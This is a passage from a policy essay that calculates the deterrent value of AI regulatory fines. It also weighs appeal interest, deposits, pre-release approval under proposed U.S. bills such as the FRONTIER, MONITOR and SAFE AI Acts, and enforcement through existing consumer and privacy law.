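| Announced fine (F) | $100m | $1.5bn | Evidence: British Airways' final fine, just under 0.2% of turnover; the 3% ceiling |
| Detection (d) | 20% | 90% | Assumption |
| Agency action (a) | 20% | 80% | Assumption |
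| Share surviving (f) | 10% | 80% | Low: evidence, British Airways (11%). High: assumption |
| Collection (c) | 100% | 100% | Evidence: Irish fines that became payable |
| Wait for payment | 5 years | 5 years | Evidence: WhatsApp's Irish appeal |

At 10 percent interest, five years' delay divides the value of the fine by 1.61.

Low: 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 1 × $100 million / 1.61 = about $250,000

High: 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 1 × $1.5 billion / 1.61 = about $540 million

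The gain of $100 million falls between them, so the threat may or may not work. A fine at the 3 percent ceiling deters the company if d × a × f is above about 11 percent, which a competent regulator could manage, but a fine of $100 million can't, because it is no larger than the gain. The company's lawyers will therefore care less about the ceiling than about the first few fines, which will show how close to it regulators are willing to go.

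Under SB 53, the developer would lose $1 million and gain $100 million even if California were certain to detect, prosecute and collect. The state would need to prove a hundred separate violations to take the gain away. F is the weak factor, and only the legislature can raise it. The law's defenders can fairly answer that it is mainly about disclosure, and that a developer proven to have lied about safety would lose customers and perhaps government contracts.

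### Making appeals cost something

In the European calculation, delay alone reduces the fine's value by 38 percent. Charging interest during an appeal would offset some or all of that loss. On a €1 billion fine, 4 percent interest would raise the payment's value in today's terms from €621 million to about €755 million, and 10 percent interest would restore the full €1 billion.

Regulators could also demand a deposit or a bank guarantee, as the Rome court did with OpenAI. This adds little against a very large company, because the regulator would collect the fine anyway, but it adds far more against a company like Character.AI, which may not exist when the appeal ends.

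The objection to both measures is that they charge a company for using its right to appeal, and courts do annul fines, as they did Amazon's and OpenAI's. The state should therefore also pay interest on the deposit when a fine is annulled. If Amazon had deposited its €746 million in 2021, Luxembourg would have owed about €140 million in interest at 4 percent by the time of the annulment, although it would have had the use of the money in the meantime. That risk would probably make regulators prepare their cases more carefully. Small companies would need an exemption from deposits, since a start-up that had to lock up its cash could go under before a court heard its case.

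### Approval before release

The remedies discussed so far make a penalty after a breach more likely or more painful. A regulator that must approve a model before release doesn't need to detect a breach, win an appeal or collect a fine. Delay hurts the company, as it does under a suspension order, because the company earns nothing from the model while it waits.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place. None had become law as of December 4, 2026.

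Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a developer might not know in advance what would get a model blocked, and courts have annulled fines over lesser defects. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act has the strictest release rule, which would require approval before an advanced model comes out. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, which would raise the chance of detection more than any other proposed measure. It would also make developers liable when their models cause unintended harm to third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

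The cost of requiring approval falls mainly on safe models. Suppose a review takes three months, a new model earns $50 million a month, and one model in twenty is dangerous enough to block. For each dangerous model, nineteen safe ones are then delayed, at a cost of 19 × $150 million, or $2.85 billion. If the reviewers recognize only half of the dangerous models, the cost for each one they stop is $5.7 billion. That is too much to pay to prevent misleading advertisements, but worth paying if the model would have helped someone start an epidemic. People who disagree about approval mostly differ over which of these harms they have in mind and how well they think anyone can test for the danger.

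Approval has other weaknesses. An administration could delay the model of a company it dislikes. Large developers can afford the process more easily than smaller rivals. A developer abroad can publish a model without approval. And a license to release doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally.

The alternative is to enforce existing laws. Consumer-protection and data-protection law apply whatever the technology, agencies know how to use them, and courts have already settled many of the questions that a new statute would reopen. Italy stopped ChatGPT with an ordinary privacy law within four months of its launch. Vergnolle also favors enforcing existing law in the case of Grok. New rules also give the same staff more to enforce, at least until a legislature funds more positions.

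This argument is strong for frequent, limited harms, where an agency can learn from the first case and punish the next, but weaker when the first case is a disaster. If a model helps to cause $500 billion of damage, even the developer with $50 billion in revenue could not cover it, however much detection and collection improve. Existing law also applies mostly after release, by which time people may have copied a published model onto thousands of computers that no regulator can reach.
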